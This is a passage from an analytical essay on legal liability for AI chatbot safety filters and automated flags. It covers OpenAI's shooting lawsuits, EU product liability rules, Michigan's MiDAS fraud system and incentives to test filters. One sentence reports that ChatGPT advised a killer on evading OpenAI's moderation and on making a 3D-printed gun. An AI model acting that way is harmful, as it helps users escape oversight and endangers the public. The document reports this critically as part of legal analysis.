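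OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. Its arguments became public on 7 December 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It argues that no law required it to report the conversations or the crime, and that a chatbot developer does not have a therapist's duty to warn. It made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, adding that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

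Both sides have a good argument about incentives. If a flag creates a duty to act, a company that never looks for danger is safer in court than one that looks and hesitates, but without that duty, a company can advertise its monitoring and then ignore what it finds. American law partly addresses this by requiring anyone who voluntarily takes on a protective task to use reasonable care, though the rule normally applies only if they made the danger worse or others relied on them. The people of Tumbler Ridge didn't know about OpenAI's monitoring, so they can hardly have relied on it.

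Even if there was a duty, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a report would have led the police to prevent the attack. OpenAI's figures do not establish whether it took reasonable care. The company says that ChatGPT refused the killer's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures show that the safeguards often worked, but the refusals could equally be evidence that the company had 1,800 warnings. The figures also don't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. IT之家 cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the killer on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun.

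Product liability claims can avoid the question of duty because they concern the chatbot's design, not a failure to call the police. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. Design claims can also survive a Section 230 defence. Massachusetts's highest court rejected that defence in April 2026 in a case about Instagram's effects on children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

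One missed danger does not prove that a filter's design is defective, because every filter misses some. In many states, the plaintiff has to show that a safer design was feasible. The best evidence would be another filter that misses fewer dangers on the same traffic without blocking many more harmless requests. This comparison requires knowing how often each filter misses dangers and how often it blocks harmless requests.

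### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has made such claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, so details will vary by country. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantially changed product can count as new, and replacing the model behind a chatbot might well be a substantial change.

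The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A chatbot and its filters would probably count as one product, so a filter that let through instructions for a weapon could make the whole chatbot defective. The company can't reduce what it owes the victim merely because a criminal also contributed to the harm.

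The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not lost income by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own name is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The recruiter therefore gets nothing for the lost work. Someone who developed a diagnosed psychiatric illness after a false report to the police might have a claim, but would have to show that the product was unsafe and not just wrong.

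Evidence is where the directive changes most. Once the injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
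- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

A court can also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules have a gap for filters that nobody has tested. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. A company that hides a bad test result faces a presumption of defect, but one that never ran the test has no result to disclose. The injured person would then have to rely on the rule about complexity. However, the company can't defend itself by claiming ignorance of the defect. In countries that keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, it must show that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the problem. It can't show this if a test that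 any competent team could have run would have revealed it.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law on AI and negligence, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

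### Michigan's false fraud accusations

Lawsuits over automated flags have led to compensation before, though the defendant was a government. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system for finding fraudulent benefit claims. It compared claimants' stated earnings with employers' reports. Employers reported wages by quarter, and MiDAS could spread these evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost their job could appear to have been earning while claiming benefits.

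The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that they no longer used. If they didn't answer within about ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take both from people's wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the period up to August 2015:

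| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Some accounts give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings. All of these figures are shares of accusations that were wrong, so the precision of the fully automated findings was about 15%. Accusations with human involvement were wrong far less often, but nearly half were still wrong, so the results still needed to be measured.

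Grant Bauserman and two other people sued in September 2015, after the agency had taken Bauserman's tax refunds. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek money from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. The agency had separately refunded about $21 million.

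Unlike a banned chatbot user, the claimants could hold a state agency to constitutional rules and easily count the money it had taken from them. Even so, they waited more than eight years for the settlement. The agency could have found the problem in weeks by having people check a few hundred randomly chosen accusations before it took anyone's money. If 85% of accusations were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 170 mistakes.

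### How liability affects testing

Good test results can help a company defend itself. Judges have often assessed negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

The filter in the running example flags 4,080 users, about 4,000 of them harmless, and an independent second check would clear all but 40 of the harmless ones. At 15 minutes a case and $50 an hour, the check costs about $51,000. If a wrongful ban does only $100 of harm on average, the check prevents $396,000 of harm. It also wrongly clears 4 violators, but they would have to do about $86,000 of damage each before the check cost more than it saved. A company that runs the check and publishes the results has strong evidence of reasonable care.

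The same figures can count against a company that doesn't act on them. If it knows that 98% of its flags are wrong and keeps banning people, a lawyer can call this a known defect. The judge in *Lawshe* dismissed the claims over the first report partly because Lawshe had alleged only that "a substantial percentage" of matches were false, without facts about how often the matching was wrong. If Verizon had published a high error rate, Lawshe could have quoted it. An immunity that a company loses only through malice or recklessness therefore gives the company a reason not to measure its error rate.

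Writing down a cost calculation can be risky too. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, even when they had done so carefully. A memo that accepts 99 false reports to the police for each real killer would look bad in court, although any company that reports people has implicitly chosen some ratio of this kind.

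Ignorance isn't a complete defence, because failing to test can itself be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried suitable radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless. That precedent would help someone suing over an untested filter, though a user who lost a $20 subscription is unlikely to sue.

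A simple example shows how these incentives add up. Suppose a company thinks its filter is equally likely to be good or bad. If it doesn't test the filter, it expects to pay $1 million in claims. A test costs $100,000. A good result would cut the claims to $500,000. A bad result would raise them to $3 million, unless the company spends $2 million on fixing the filter, which would bring the claims down to $500,000. It would choose the fix, because $2.5 million is less than $3 million. The expected cost of testing is therefore

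0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = $1.6 million.

The company saves $600,000 by not testing, and its users are left with a filter that may be bad.

### Three ways to change the incentive

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Section 230(c)(2) and the immunity for child abuse reports are existing safe harbours, but neither requires evidence that the filter is accurate. Ohio, by contrast, has since 2018 given companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security standard. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing, although only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

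Governments could instead require companies to report their error rates, so no company gains by refusing to measure them. Or courts could shift the burden of proof, making a company show that its filter was right when it has no test results or records of the decision. In the example, suppose a safe harbour eliminates the claims once a filter passes, while under a shifted burden a company with no tests pays the full $3 million.

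| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Safe harbour | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Shifted burden | $3 million | $1.6 million |
| Safe harbour and shifted burden | $3 million | $1.1 million |
| Mandatory testing and reporting | Not allowed | $1.6 million |

With these numbers, the safe harbour alone isn't quite enough to get the company to test, because the company would still have to pay to fix a bad filter. If the fix cost $1.5 million instead of $2 million, testing would cost $850,000 and the company would do it. A safe harbour therefore works best for filters that are already good or cheap to improve, which are not the ones that most need testing.

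The protection also takes compensation away from people whom an approved filter harms, so its conditions have to be strict. Companies could meet weak conditions while testing poorly, as some laboratories did under the DNA software standard. The protection should cover only the version, languages and type of consequence that an independent tester has examined, and only while the error rates stay below a stated limit. A company that ignores a user's evidence on appeal should lose the protection in that case.

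Mandatory reporting covers the small harms that nobody sues over, but companies may resist it if every figure can be used against them in court. Air accident investigation offers one solution. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but the facts its investigators collect can still be used as evidence. Legislators could similarly keep a company's published error rates out of individual lawsuits but let each user obtain the records of their own case. But someone like Lawshe needs the overall rate to show that a company was reckless, so it might be better to exclude the figures only if the company responded to a bad result within a fixed time, such as 90 days.

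Shifting the burden of proof to the company is the most direct answer to missing records, and it doesn't require a regulator to choose a pass mark. The user should first have to show a plausible mistake, as the recruiter could with the job advertisement, or spammers would sue too. The rule should not cover ordinary blocks, because companies would then keep millions of private conversations to defend themselves. Its main weakness is that it helps only people who go to court. If a ban cost someone $240, even an easy case may not be worth bringing unless users can sue together or a regulator can act for them.
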